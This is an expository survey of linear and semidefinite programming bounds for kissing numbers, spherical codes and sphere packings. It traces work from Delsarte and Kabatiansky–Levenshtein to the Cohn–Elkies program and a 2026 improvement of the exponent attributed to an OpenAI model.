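For particular values of n and s, a computer can usually improve on these formulas by solving Delsarte's linear program on a fine grid of values of t. The output is not yet a proof, because the inequality 1 + Σ f_k P_k(t) ≤ 0 may fail slightly between grid points. Anstreicher's solution is to bound the failure. Suppose that 1 + Σ f_k P_k(t) is at most some δ < 1 on the whole interval. Dividing every coefficient by 1 − δ then restores the inequality, and the proven bound becomes

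A(n, s) ≤ 1 + (f₁ + … + f_d)/(1 − δ).

Anstreicher applied this to kissing arrangements of opposite pairs, for which it is enough to consider even polynomials and values of t from 0 to 1/2. He used a grid of 2,001 points and calculated how far the polynomial could rise between grid points from its second derivative near each peak.

Without this step, the result can be too low. The program that looks for a test polynomial minimises the bound, so removing constraints can only lower the result. Liberti, in *Mathematical programming bounds for kissing numbers*, mistakenly argues that any finite grid gives a valid bound because removing constraints relaxes the problem. Liberti's value in four dimensions is 25.5581, below 25.5584, the lowest bound obtainable with any test polynomial. Both numbers round down to 25, so the error does not change the integer bound here.

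Sometimes a numerical solution suggests an exact one. In 16 dimensions, Anstreicher's numerical solution looked like a multiple of t²(t² − θ)²(t² − 1/4), with √θ near 0.185. Setting θ = 3/88 gave exact rational coefficients and a bound of 8,160 points. A code of that size would need 2890/3 points at right angles to each of its points. This is not a whole number, so no such code exists, and because the number of points is even, the bound drops to 8,158.

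Odlyzko and Sloane solved the general kissing problem in this way for dimensions up to 24, using polynomials of degree up to 30. Their bounds improve on Levenshtein's formula in every dimension from 3 to 23 except 8, but usually by only a few percent.

### Triples of points

Pair counts miss many geometric constraints. In a kissing arrangement containing a point x, two points cannot both lie within 30 degrees of the point opposite x, because they would then be less than 60 degrees apart. So at most one point has inner product below −√3/2 with x. This constraint does not follow from Delsarte's inequalities, and Odlyzko and Sloane added it to their linear program to improve the bound in dimension 17.

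Bachoc and Vallentin (2007), in *New upper bounds for kissing numbers from semidefinite programming*, found a systematic way to use triples of points, by adapting a method that Schrijver had developed for binary codes. Fix a point z of the code. For two other points x and y, write u = ⟨x, z⟩, v = ⟨y, z⟩ and t = ⟨x, y⟩. Removing the components of x and y along z and rescaling the rest to length 1 leaves two unit vectors in n − 1 dimensions. Their inner product is

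(t − uv)/√((1 − u²)(1 − v²)).

Schoenberg's theorem applies to these vectors even if each has its own weight, and the weight may depend on the distance from z. Let Q_k(u, v, t) be the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k for n − 1 dimensions, evaluated at this inner product and multiplied by ((1 − u²)(1 − v²))^(k/2), which turns it into a polynomial in u, v and t. For every polynomial p,

Σ p(u) p(v) Q_k(u, v, t) ≥ 0,

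where x and y run over the code. The freedom to choose p makes this stronger than Delsarte's inequality. For instance, p can be large only for points nearly opposite z. The inequality holds for every p of a given degree exactly when the matrix whose entries are the sums of u^i v^j Q_k(u, v, t) is positive semidefinite. An optimisation problem with a linear objective and conditions of this kind is called a semidefinite program.

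To get a bound, sum over all z in the code as well. Let F(u, v, t) be a symmetric polynomial that combines these expressions in such a way that its sum over all triples of code points is never negative. Suppose also that 3F(u, u, 1) ≤ −1 for u from −1 to s, and that F(u, v, t) ≤ 0 for all inner products that three distinct code points can have. The N triples with x = y = z contribute N·F(1, 1, 1). Those with exactly two equal points contribute at most −N(N − 1), and the others contribute nothing positive. Hence 0 ≤ N·F(1, 1, 1) − N(N − 1), or

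N ≤ 1 + F(1, 1, 1).

The computer also has to certify that F is non-positive on a region in three variables, where checking points on a grid would be impractical. Bachoc and Vallentin wrote −F as a combination of sums of squares, each multiplied by a polynomial that is non-negative on the region. Finding sums of squares is a semidefinite problem, so a single semidefinite program can search for F and certify its sign. They then checked the solution in rational arithmetic, which made the bounds rigorous.

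Numerical instability stopped their calculation at dimension ten. Mittelmann and Vallentin (2009), in *High accuracy semidefinite programming bounds for kissing numbers*, extended it to dimension 24 by using numbers of 200 to 300 binary digits. All kissing number bounds in the table are rounded down.

| Dimension | Levenshtein bound | Linear programming | Bachoc and Vallentin | Mittelmann and Vallentin |
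|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| 6 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 78 |
| 7 | 142 | 140 | 135 | 134 |
| 10 | 605 | 595 | 567 | 554 |
| 16 | 8,364 | 8,313 | – | 7,355 |
| 23 | 130,340 | 128,096 | – | 124,416 |

The largest improvement over linear programming is about 12%, in dimension 16. Later calculations with higher-degree polynomials gained little more. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (Bockhaus and Glazyrin, 2026) uses comparison figures that correspond to bounds of 553 in dimension 10, 7,320 in dimension 16 and 122,351 in dimension 23.

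### Exact solutions

A proof that a particular code is the best possible usually needs a bound exactly equal to the code's size, but a numerical solution only comes close. Making it exact is difficult because the matrices in an optimal solution have some zero eigenvalues, which rounding can make slightly negative. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, first find the eigenvectors for these zero eigenvalues and express them with rational numbers, then change coordinates to remove them from the problem. The remaining matrices have only positive eigenvalues, so small adjustments can make them satisfy all the equations exactly.

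They used this method to prove that the unit vectors of the Kerdock line sets are optimal in dimensions 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 among all spherical codes, including those without opposite pairs. In 1,024 dimensions, the code has 1,050,624 points at threshold 1/32, while the Levenshtein bound is 1,066,496. The method did not settle dimension four, because the three-point bound there appears to stay slightly above 24.

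de Laat, Leijenhorst and de Muinck Keizer (2024), in *Optimality and uniqueness of the D₄ root system*, settled it with constraints on up to four points. Their bound is exactly 24, and the conditions for equality show that only one arrangement attains it, up to rotation and reflection. In dimension six, the same method lowered the upper bound from 78 to 77. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) includes a short proof of the four-point bound and uses its equality case.

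Exact solutions also exist for a related problem with balls of different sizes. The average kissing number is the supremum, over all finite packings, of the average number of neighbours per ball. Bockhaus and Glazyrin multiplied each Gegenbauer polynomial by a function of the two radii, which turned Delsarte's linear program into a semidefinite one that still uses only pairs. They proved that the average kissing numbers in dimensions 8 and 24 are 240 and 196,560, the same as for equal balls. In five dimensions they lowered the upper bound from 64.02 to 46.66.

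### The cost in higher dimensions

The size of a three-point program depends on the degree of its polynomials, and the dimension n affects only their coefficients. The calculation in 1,024 dimensions was possible because the threshold 1/32 is so small that total degree 36 was enough. Solving the program still took about two and a half days, compared with less than four minutes for the 16-dimensional code.

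At a fixed threshold s, the degree has to grow with n. For s = 1/2 and n = 768, Delsarte's method needs a degree of about 120. A sum of squares of that degree in u, v and t is built from 39,711 monomials, compared with 1,330 at degree 36, and symmetry reduces both numbers by a similar factor. If the three-point program needs a comparable degree, its matrices would have about 30 times as many rows as at degree 36, and solving it would take many thousands of times longer.

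Using more points makes the computation grow faster. Four points have six inner products, so the polynomials have six variables instead of three. De Laat and colleagues used polynomials of degree up to 16, which was too low to improve the bound in most dimensions other than four and six. The program is simpler if only a few inner products can occur in the code. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes three-point bounds for such codes, with one constraint for each possible triple.

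In principle, a computer could find every kissing number. Vallentin (2025), in *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, points out that the question of whether 13 balls can touch a central one in three dimensions can be written as a statement about 39 real numbers, which a general algorithm of Tarski's can decide. No existing computer could carry out the computation. The bounds on pairs and on four points are the first two levels of the Lasserre hierarchy, a sequence of bounds that reaches the exact answer after finitely many levels, but nobody has yet computed the third level for the kissing problem.

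## Why the exponent stood still from 1978 to 2025

Levenshtein's polynomials improved the 1978 bound in finite dimensions but left its exponent unchanged, because their degrees grow at the same rate. In 1996 Boyvalenkov, Danev and Bumova found how to construct polynomials that improve on Levenshtein's, but Sardari and Zargar note that these have the same limitation. Computer solutions of linear and semidefinite programs cover one dimension at a time, so they do not establish an exponent.

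Either the 1978 exponent was already the best that linear programming could give, or better test polynomials existed and nobody had found them. Evidence for better polynomials came slowly, mostly from the related problem of packing balls in Euclidean space.

### A floor under the Delsarte bound

No test polynomial can bring the upper bound from Delsarte's method down to the greedy bound. Samorodnitsky proved this in *On linear programming bounds for spherical codes and designs* (2004) with a short argument about the sizes of Gegenbauer polynomials.

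Let f be any test polynomial for a threshold s > 0, scaled so that f₀ = 1. The resulting bound is f(1), the sum of its coefficients. Let w(t) be the probability density of the inner product of two random points, which is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2). The average of f over random pairs is 1, and f is never positive below s, so the integral of f(t)w(t) from s to 1 is at least 1. Since this interval has length less than 1, f(t₀)w(t₀) ≥ 1 for some t₀ in it.

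Now write f = L + H, where L contains the terms of degree at most r and H contains the rest. Choose r as large as possible while keeping the largest zero of P_r slightly below s, by a margin of 2/√n. For every k up to r, the product P_k(t)w(t) then decreases from s to 1, and so does L(t)w(t). There are two cases:

- If L(t₀)w(t₀) ≤ ½, then H(t₀)w(t₀) ≥ ½.
- If L(t₀)w(t₀) > ½, then L(s)w(s) > ½ as well. Since f(s) ≤ 0, it follows that H(s)w(s) < −½.

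In both cases, |H(t)|w(t) is at least ½ somewhere between s and 1. But polynomials of high degree are small there. The square of P_k averages 1/m_k over random pairs, where m_k is again the dimension of the space of harmonics of degree k. A known estimate for orthogonal polynomials turns this average into a bound at each point. Up to a factor polynomial in n,

|P_k(t)|w(t) ≤ (1 − s²)^(n/4)/√m_k for t between s and 1.

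Since m_k increases with k and the coefficients of H add up to at most f(1), |H(t)|w(t) is at most f(1)(1 − s²)^(n/4)/√m_r, up to the same kind of factor. For this to reach ½, f(1) has to be at least about

√m_r · (1 − s²)^(−n/4).

The growth rate of m_r is the direct Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent, and the growth rate of (1 − s²)^(−n/2) is the greedy exponent. The floor is the square root of m_r · (1 − s²)^(−n/2), so its exponent is the average of these two exponents.

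At s = 1/2 the floor is 0.2110, between the greedy exponent of 0.1438 and the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent of 0.2779. If the greedy exponent is the true one, linear programming cannot prove it. The relative gap is larger near orthogonality, where the floor is about ¾ + ½ ln(2/s) times the greedy exponent. At s = 0.1 the floor is 0.0113 and the greedy exponent is 0.0050.

The floor was still far below the 1978 bound. In 1,000 dimensions at s = 1/2, it left open an improvement by a factor of 10^29. Binary codes had a similar gap. Samorodnitsky proved the corresponding floor for them in 2001, and Navon and Samorodnitsky raised it for larger distances in 2005, from 0.1883 to 0.1969 nats at δ = 1/4. On the sphere, nobody knew how much of the gap linear programming could close until Salmon found the exact rate in October 2026.

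### The Cohn–Elkies program

Kabatiansky and Levenshtein bounded packing density through spherical codes. Cohn and Elkies (2003), in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, found a linear program that applies to packings directly. Dmitry Gorbachev independently discovered essentially the same theorem.

The program uses functions f on n-dimensional space that depend only on the distance from the origin. The Fourier transform of such a function is

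f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) cos(2π⟨x, y⟩) dx.

Suppose that f is continuous and decays fast enough, that f̂ is never negative, that f̂(0) > 0, and that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 2. Then a packing of balls of radius 1 has at most f(0)/f̂(0) centres per unit volume.

For lattice packings, the proof takes one application of the Poisson summation formula. If a lattice Λ has one point per volume V, then

Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y),

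where x runs over Λ and y over the dual lattice, the vectors whose inner products with all members of Λ are whole numbers. Distinct centres are at least 2 apart, so only x = 0 can contribute a positive amount on the left, and the left side is at most f(0). The right side is at least f̂(0)/V, because its other terms are not negative. So 1/V, the number of centres per unit volume, is at most f(0)/f̂(0).

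If the packing instead repeats a pattern of N centres, summing over all pairs of centres gives at most N f(0) on the left. On the right, each f̂(y) is now multiplied by a squared absolute value, and the y = 0 term is N² f̂(0)/V. The number of centres per unit volume, N/V, therefore satisfies the same bound. Repeating patterns come arbitrarily close to the greatest possible density, so the theorem holds for all packings.

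Cohn and Elkies improved the best known density bounds in dimensions 4 to 36. In dimensions 8 and 24, their bounds were only 1.000001 and 1.0007071 times the densities of the E8 and Leech lattices, and they conjectured that some function in each of these two dimensions would give the exact value. Maryna Viazovska found the function for dimension 8 in 2016 and, with four colleagues, the one for dimension 24 shortly afterwards.

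In high dimensions the program was at first less successful. Cohn and Elkies could use it to recover Levenshtein's 1979 packing bound, which decreases like (e/4)^n, or 2^(−0.5573n), but they did not know how to match Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's bound of 2^(−0.5991n).

### Cohn and Zhao's comparison

Cohn and Zhao settled this question in a paper published in 2014, by turning every test polynomial for spherical codes into a function for the Cohn–Elkies program. Take a test polynomial g for codes with minimum angle θ, where θ is at least 60 degrees, and let R = 1/sin(θ/2), which is at most 2. For two points x and y, define

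f(x − y) = ∫ g(cos ∠xzy) dz,

where ∠xzy is the angle between x and y as seen from z, and z runs over all points within distance R of both.

This function meets the conditions of the program:

- For each fixed z, the values of g form a positive semidefinite matrix, because g is a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials with non-negative coefficients. Integrating over z preserves this property, which for functions on flat space means that f̂ is never negative.
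- If x and y are at least 2 apart and both lie within R of z, the angle at z is at least θ. There g is never positive, so f(x − y) ≤ 0.

If B is the volume of a ball of radius R, then f(0) = B g(1) and f̂(0) = B² g₀. The density bound from f is therefore

sinⁿ(θ/2) g(1)/g₀,

exactly what g gives when the packing bound goes through spherical codes. The Cohn–Elkies program is thus always at least as strong as the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein route. For angles below 60 degrees, a variant of the integral matches the older conversion through one extra dimension. Rodemich had proved a similar result for binary codes in 1980.

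This settled only one side of the comparison, since the program might still do no better than 2^(−0.5991n). In *New Conjectural Lower Bounds on the Optimal Density of Sphere Packings*, Torquato and Stillinger (2006) showed that the program's bound for sphere packings also has a floor, 2^(−0.7787n), which is the density they conjectured for disordered packings. Their distance statistics are a solution of the dual program, so they limit the upper bounds whether or not a packing with those statistics exists. The floor falls by a factor of √(e/8) per dimension, the same rate that Samorodnitsky's floor approaches as the minimum angle shrinks to zero.

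### Constant factors

Cohn and Zhao gained a constant factor by avoiding the extra dimension. The next gains came from their integral. When x and y are at least 2 apart, the integrand is non-positive at every z, but the program requires only that the integral be non-positive.

Sardari and Zargar used this freedom in 2020 to enlarge the radius R by a factor of 1 + c/n. For some z near the edge, the angle is then slightly smaller than θ and g can be positive, but the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones if c is small enough. The density bound is inversely proportional to the volume of the ball, so it falls by a factor of about e^c. The hard part is estimating g near its largest zero closely enough to justify a large c.

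Using Levenshtein's polynomial as g, Sardari and Zargar multiplied the previous packing bound by 0.4325 + 51/n in every dimension n ≥ 2,000. For spherical codes they used a similar integral, with a thin ring on the sphere in place of the ball. This multiplies the previous bound for spherical codes by 0.4325 in sufficiently high dimensions, for every minimum angle below 62.997 degrees.

In *Stiefel manifolds and upper bounds for spherical codes and packings* (2024), Zargar improved the factor to 1/e (about 0.368), which corresponds to c = 1, and proved that no function of this kind built from Levenshtein's polynomials can do better. The result for codes compares minimum angle θ with any larger angle θ′ up to 90 degrees, so it no longer depends on the special value 62.997 degrees. The comparison uses a code in n − 1 dimensions, whereas Sidelnikov's original inequality used n + 1. Together,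 the two changes multiply the older bound by 0.2304 on average.

Neither factor helps with nearly orthogonal vectors, because the direct bound is exponentially better for angles above 62.997 degrees.

Even for packings, the gains are modest. In 120 dimensions, the original 1978 method bounds the density by 2.45 × 10^(−17). Cohn and Zhao's argument lowers this to 2.05 × 10^(−17), Levenshtein's polynomials lower it to 7.06 × 10^(−18), and Sardari and Zargar's functions lower it to 2.63 × 10^(−18), which improves on the original bound by a factor of about nine.

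### The calculation of 2020

The first strong evidence that linear programming could improve the exponent came from physics. A conformal field theory is a quantum field theory whose symmetries include changes of scale. For theories in two dimensions, physicists collect the energies of all states in a partition function Z(τ), which satisfies Z(−1/τ) = Z(τ). The modular bootstrap uses this identity to bound the energy gap between the vacuum and the next state.

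Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli (2019), in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity*, showed that for one family of theories this calculation is essentially the Cohn–Elkies program. Poisson summation takes the place of the identity for Z, and the gap corresponds to half the square of the minimum distance between centres. The correspondence is between the two methods of proving bounds, so it does not turn a field theory into a packing.

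Both problems lead to a simpler one. A Cohn–Elkies function f can be rescaled so that f(0) = f̂(0). If f is never positive beyond distance r, the density bound is the volume of a ball of radius r/2, so a smaller r gives a better bound. The function g = f̂ − f satisfies g(0) = 0, has Fourier transform −g, and is nonnegative for |x| ≥ r. The simpler problem is to find the smallest r that any such g allows. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that this r is also the smallest possible in their program. Salmon notes in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is ½ − 1/π* (2026) that mathematicians recognised the importance of this simpler problem only much later.

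Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues solved it numerically in up to 4,096 dimensions in *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020). They wrote g as a combination of 2N standard functions, each a polynomial in |x|² times e^(−π|x|²). Taking the Fourier transform of any of these functions only changes its sign. In nearly all cases, the best combination had a single zero at r and double zeros at N − 1 larger distances. The dual problem then becomes a system of 2N equations for N distances and N positive weights. They solved this system by Newton's method, using the solution for a smaller N to guess the next one. This was much faster than general linear programming software, which could not go far beyond N = 100.

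The table gives each density bound as the number x in 2^(−xn). The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein column includes the improvements by Levenshtein and by Cohn and Zhao.

| Dimension | Cohn–Elkies program | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.55824 | 0.54749 | 0.01075 |
| 1,024 | 0.57370 | 0.56553 | 0.00816 |
| 2,048 | 0.58418 | 0.57737 | 0.00682 |
| 4,096 | 0.59120 | 0.58508 | 0.00611 |

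The difference shrinks as the dimension grows, so the question was whether it tends to zero. Over the last three rows it falls by 0.00135 and then by 0.00070, roughly half as much. If each further doubling of the dimension halves the decrease, the difference levels off near 0.0054. The program's own rate would then be 0.6044, compared with the 1978 rate of 0.5991.

Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues were very confident in the first three decimal places of 0.6044 and fairly confident in the fourth. They also proposed an exact value, √(e/2π) per dimension, which is equivalent to r/√n tending to 1/π. From their data, they estimated that this limit was between 0.318287 and 0.318333, a range that contains 1/π ≈ 0.318310. They had no derivation, not even a heuristic one, and wrote that they had "no great faith" in the exact formula. OpenAI proved the formula correct in August 2026.

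The conjectured improvement is exponential but small, lowering the density bound by a factor of about 40 in 1,000 dimensions. By Cohn and Zhao's comparison, if the Cohn–Elkies program cannot go below a certain density, Delsarte's method for spherical codes cannot go below that density divided by sinⁿ(θ/2). At s = 1/2, the conjectured rate therefore implies a lower limit of ½ ln(2e/π), or 0.2742, far above Samorodnitsky's 0.2110. If the conjecture holds, linear programming could improve the bound at this threshold by at most the same factor of about 40 in 1,000 dimensions. For thresholds below about 0.135, the comparison gives no lower limit.

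The calculation also showed that the program rarely gives the true density. If a packing attained the bound, the average number of balls touching each ball could be computed from the optimal solution. In every dimension up to 250 except 1, 2, 8, 24, 180, 181 and 192, this average was larger than linear programming bounds on spherical codes allow. The researchers did not expect a packing to attain the bound in dimensions 180, 181 or 192 either.

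### The missing test functions

By 2025 there was good numerical evidence that linear programming could prove better bounds for packings. The evidence for codes was less clear. In 2001, Barg and Jaffe studied Delsarte's program for binary codes of length 1,000 and conjectured that it could not improve on the 1977 bound of McEliece and colleagues. This was still the common belief in 2020, when Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues pointed out that their result on packings cast doubt on it, since the 1978 bound is the counterpart of the 1977 bound for codes. According to Salmon, Gil Kalai was still asking in 2024 what the true limit was.

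Proving a better exponent required a family of functions for all large n, with verifiable signs. Cohn and Elkies explained in 2003 why such functions were hard to find. They looked for f in the form (1 − |x|²)A(x)², in units where the minimum distance is 1, so that f is non-positive beyond that distance. If f̂ is positive inside some ball and zero outside it, small changes to A that preserve the ball keep f̂ non-negative. Ordinary calculus then finds the best A, which gives only Levenshtein's 1979 bound.

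In better functions, f̂ touches zero at many distances, and a small change to A can make f̂ negative at any of them. Finding the best A therefore requires knowing where these zeros are. Cohn and Elkies formulated this problem but could not solve it.

The 2020 calculation located the zeros numerically, one dimension at a time, and found that they followed a regular pattern. When N is large, the squares of roughly the first 2N/π distances are almost evenly spaced, and then the spacing changes abruptly. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues conjectured a formula for the whole pattern but had no explanation for the change, and nobody had used the pattern to construct a family of test functions.

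## The improved exponent of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, two of which concern linear programming bounds. The first proves the conjectured rate of the Cohn–Elkies program. The second gives the missing family of test polynomials for codes, which lowers the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent for every threshold s between 0 and 1, even after the cap step. It also lowers the 1977 exponent for binary codes at every relative distance δ between 0 and 1/2.

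An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. OpenAI estimated that the tokens for all ten solutions cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model also wrote out each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outside experts have also worked through the ideas. Barg rewrote the binary proof in terms of coding theory and called the improvement small but conceptually important.

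### From lines to subspaces

In one reading of the 1978 proof, each code point x receives a unit vector u_x in a D-dimensional space. The bound is roughly D, because these vectors are close to orthogonal on average. OpenAI replaced the line spanned by u_x with a d-dimensional subspace E_x. A D-dimensional space has room for at most D/d mutually orthogonal subspaces of this size. If being close to orthogonal on average is again enough, the bound falls by a factor of d.

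The subspaces have to move with the points, so that any rotation taking x to y also takes E_x to E_y. Let P_x be the matrix that projects vectors orthogonally onto E_x. The overlap of two subspaces is

K(x, y) = tr(P_x P_y),

where tr is the trace. It equals d when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. It is never negative, because it is the sum of the squared inner products between an orthonormal basis of E_x and one of E_y. Since the subspaces rotate with the points, K depends only on t = ⟨x, y⟩.

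As a simple example, let E_x consist of all vectors perpendicular to x. Then D = n, d = n − 1, P_x = I − xxᵀ, and the overlap is K = n − 2 + t².

### The central inequality

Suppose there are D × D matrices B₁, …, Bₙ and a number Λ > s, with Λ ≥ 0, such that

B₁ᵀB₁ + … + BₙᵀBₙ = I

and, for every point x of the sphere and every vector u in E_x,

(x₁B₁ᵀ + … + xₙBₙᵀ)u = √Λ u.

Then every spherical code C with threshold s satisfies

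|C| ≤ ((1 − s)/(Λ − s)) · (D/d).

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for single vectors. Let N = |C|, and sum over all ordered pairs of code points:

- Σ K ≥ N²d²/D, by the trace inequality, because the sum of the N projections is a D × D matrix with trace Nd.
- Σ (t − Λ)K ≥ 0, which is the step that needs the matrices B_i.
- Σ (t − s)K ≤ N(1 − s)d, because K is never negative and only the pairs with x = y have t > s.

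As before, we write t − s as (t − Λ) + (Λ − s). These three facts then give (Λ − s)N²d²/D ≤ N(1 − s)d, which is the inequality.

For the second fact, define n matrices for each point x by

Θ_{x,i} = x_i P_x − √Λ B_i P_x.

The entrywise products of Θ_{x,i} and Θ_{y,i}, summed over all entries and over i, total (t − Λ)K. The product of the two first terms contributes tK. The product of the two second terms contributes ΛK by the first condition on the B_i, and each of the two mixed products contributes −ΛK by the second. When the total is summed over all pairs of code points, each i contributes the sum of the squared entries of the matrix Σ_x Θ_{x,i}, so the result cannot be negative.

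When d grows exponentially with n, its exponent is subtracted from the exponent of D. The factor (1 − s)/(Λ − s) does not affect the exponent as long as Λ stays a fixed distance above s.

### Still a Delsarte test polynomial

The proof never leaves Delsarte's method. Its test polynomial is

F(t) = (t − s)K(t).

The function (t − s)K is never positive for t ≤ s. It is the sum of (Λ − s)K and (t − Λ)K, both of which form positive semidefinite matrices on every finite set of points, so its Gegenbauer coefficients are non-negative by Schoenberg's theorem. Its value at t = 1 is (1 − s)d, and its constant coefficient is at least (Λ − s)d²/D. Delsarte's theorem then gives the same inequality.

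The 1978 polynomials have the form (t − s)A(t)², with a single square. For binary codes, Barg describes the new polynomial as t − s times a sum of d² squares. None of these squares depends only on the distance between the codewords, but their sum does. Barg and Nogin had earlier looked for the best polynomial with a single square and found the classical one again. Even the simple overlap n − 2 + t² is not the square of a polynomial, since it has no real zeros for n > 2.

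Bachoc and Vallentin had already used the same kind of harmonics in their three-point bounds, but around one fixed code point. Letting the subspace move with each point keeps the problem limited to pairs of points and a single function of t. According to Barg, nobody had anticipated this, and if OpenAI's account of the work is accurate, the idea came from the model.

### Building the subspaces

Take x as the north pole of the sphere. Any other point except the south pole can be written as tx + √(1 − t²) ξ, where t gives its latitude and ξ is a unit vector perpendicular to x. The subspace E_x corresponds to the harmonics Y(ξ) of degree k in the directions perpendicular to x. On an ordinary sphere these are the functions cos kφ and sin kφ of the longitude φ. In n dimensions there are

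d = "n + k − 2 choose k" − "n + k − 4 choose k − 2"

independent ones. This is n − 1 for k = 1, and it grows exponentially when k is proportional to n.

For every i ≥ k, the harmonics of degree i on the whole sphere contain exactly one copy of this space. It consists of functions of the form

p(t)(1 − t²)^(k/2) Y(ξ),

where p is a fixed polynomial of degree i − k. When k = 0, only functions of latitude remain, one line for each degree, as in the 1978 proof.

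The common D-dimensional space consists of all harmonics of degrees k to L. Multiplying a harmonic of degree i by one of the n coordinates gives a harmonic of degree i + 1 plus one of degree i − 1. The matrices B₁, …, Bₙ are suitably scaled versions of these n operations. Each degree contains only one copy of E_x, so by symmetry x₁B₁ + … + xₙBₙ can only move the copy in one degree to neighbouring degrees and multiply it by a number.

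OpenAI calculated these numbers and combined the two directions between each pair of neighbouring degrees into one symmetric entry,

w_i = c_i · [1 − k(n + k − 3)/((i + 1)(n + i − 2))],

where c_i is the entry in the same position of the 1978 matrix, whose eigenvalues are the zeros of a Gegenbauer polynomial. For k = 0 the two matrices agree.

Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with w_k, …, w_{L−1} directly above and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The corresponding eigenvector determines the proportions in which E_x combines its copies from the different degrees.

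OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote after reading the original chains of thought, describes an incorrect first guess for the entries in the case of binary codes. The guess, √((j − k + 1)(n − j − k))/n, came from the known recurrence for a related family of polynomials. For n = 8, k = 1 and L = 7, it gives Λ = 3/4 and an upper bound of about 72.6 on the size of codes with minimum distance 2. This bound is false, because the 128 strings of length 8 with an even number of ones form such a code. The correct entries give Λ ≈ 0.569 and a bound of about 261.8.

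### The two-parameter family

Let k = bn and L = an, with 0 ≤ b < a, and let n grow. The entries w_i increase with i, so the estimates of the largest eigenvalue from the 1978 case also work here. They give

Λ → 2(a − b)(1 + a + b)/((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))).

Write H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u ln u. By Stirling's formula, D has exponent H(a) and d has exponent H(b). If the limit of Λ exceeds s, then

(1/n) ln A(n, s) ≤ H(a) − H(b) + o(1).

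Setting b = 0 recovers the direct Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound.

A positive b lowers Λ, because the factor (1 − t²)^(k/2) vanishes at x and makes it harder for the functions to concentrate near x. To bring Λ back up to s, a has to increase by about 2b/√(1 − s²), which raises H(a) by an amount proportional to b. The offsetting reduction, H(b), is about b ln(e/b). Since the logarithm grows without limit as b shrinks, the reduction exceeds the increase for every s once b is small enough.

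At s = 1/2, the 1978 choice is a = 0.0774 and b = 0, with exponent 0.2782. The best choice in the new family is close to a = 0.0857 and b = 0.0037, which gives the exponent H(a) − H(b) = 0.2998 − 0.0244 = 0.2754. This is lower even than the 1978 bound's exponent after the cap step, 0.2779. For the new family, the cap step lowers the exponent only at thresholds above about 0.55. The table includes the step wherever it does.

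| Threshold s | 1978 exponent | Two-parameter family |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0176 | 0.0176 |
| 0.25 | 0.0839 | 0.0837 |
| 0.5 | 0.2779 | 0.2754 |
| 0.75 | 0.6245 | 0.6218 |
| 0.9 | 1.0826 | 1.0800 |

The gain is very small for nearly orthogonal vectors. When s is small, the best b is about s⁴/16, and the exponent falls by about the same amount. At s = 0.1, the reduction is 0.000006.

The new family may give no gain in a given dimension, because k must be a whole number. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 divides the bound by n − 1. But keeping Λ above s then requires a larger L, which multiplies D by a factor that hardly depends on n, roughly 440 at s = 0.5 and 170,000 at s = 0.1. So at s = 0.1, the new family should improve on the 1978 construction only in dimensions above about 170,000.

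### The full hierarchy

Some spaces other than spaces of harmonics also contain a copy of E_x. The space of lists of n harmonics of degree i splits into three parts under rotation. Two correspond to harmonics of degrees i − 1 and i + 1. The third is a space of tensors, arrays of numbers that transform in a particular way under rotation, and it also contains a copy of E_x when i ≥ k ≥ 1. Including such spaces increases D, but also Λ.

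The subspace E_x can itself be a more general space of tensors. Mathematicians classify these spaces by Young diagrams, arrangements of boxes in rows of decreasing length. At level r of the hierarchy, E_x has a diagram with r rows of lengths b₁n, …, b_r n, and the spaces that make up the D-dimensional one have up to r + 1 rows, of lengths up to a₁n, …, a_{r+1}n. The lengths have to alternate:

a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > … > b_r > a_{r+1} ≥ 0.

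With x_i = a_i(1 + a_i) and y_j = b_j(1 + b_j), let R_i be the product of x_i − y_j over all j, divided by the product of x_i − x_j over all j ≠ i. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The condition on Λ becomes

2 Σ R_i √x_i/(1 + 2a_i) > s,

and the exponent is then at most

H(a₁) + … + H(a_{r+1}) − H(b₁) − … − H(b_r).

Level 0 is the 1978 bound, and level 1 with a₂ = 0 is the two-parameter family.

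OpenAI proved that each level gives a strictly lower exponent than the one before, at every threshold, with or without the cap step. Part of the reason is again the logarithm, since for small ε a new row of length εn in the diagram of E_x lowers the exponent by about ε ln(1/ε), while restoring Λ raises it only by an amount proportional to ε.

For the kissing number, level 2 already gives an exponent of 0.39661 bits, or 0.2749 nats. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the 1978 bound by a factor of about 20. The hierarchy's best exponent is an infimum over infinitely many levels, but this does not rule out a better exponent from some other test polynomial. Salmon determined the exact limit of the method two months later.

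### The rate of the Cohn–Elkies program

For sphere packings, OpenAI found the exact limit of the Cohn–Elkies program in high dimensions. The n-th root of the best density bound it can prove in n dimensions tends to √(e/(2π)), about 0.6577. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues had conjectured this limit in 2020 from numerical work. It implies that the density of any packing is at most 2^(−0.6044n + o(n)), which improves the 1978 bound of 2^(−0.5991n + o(n)).

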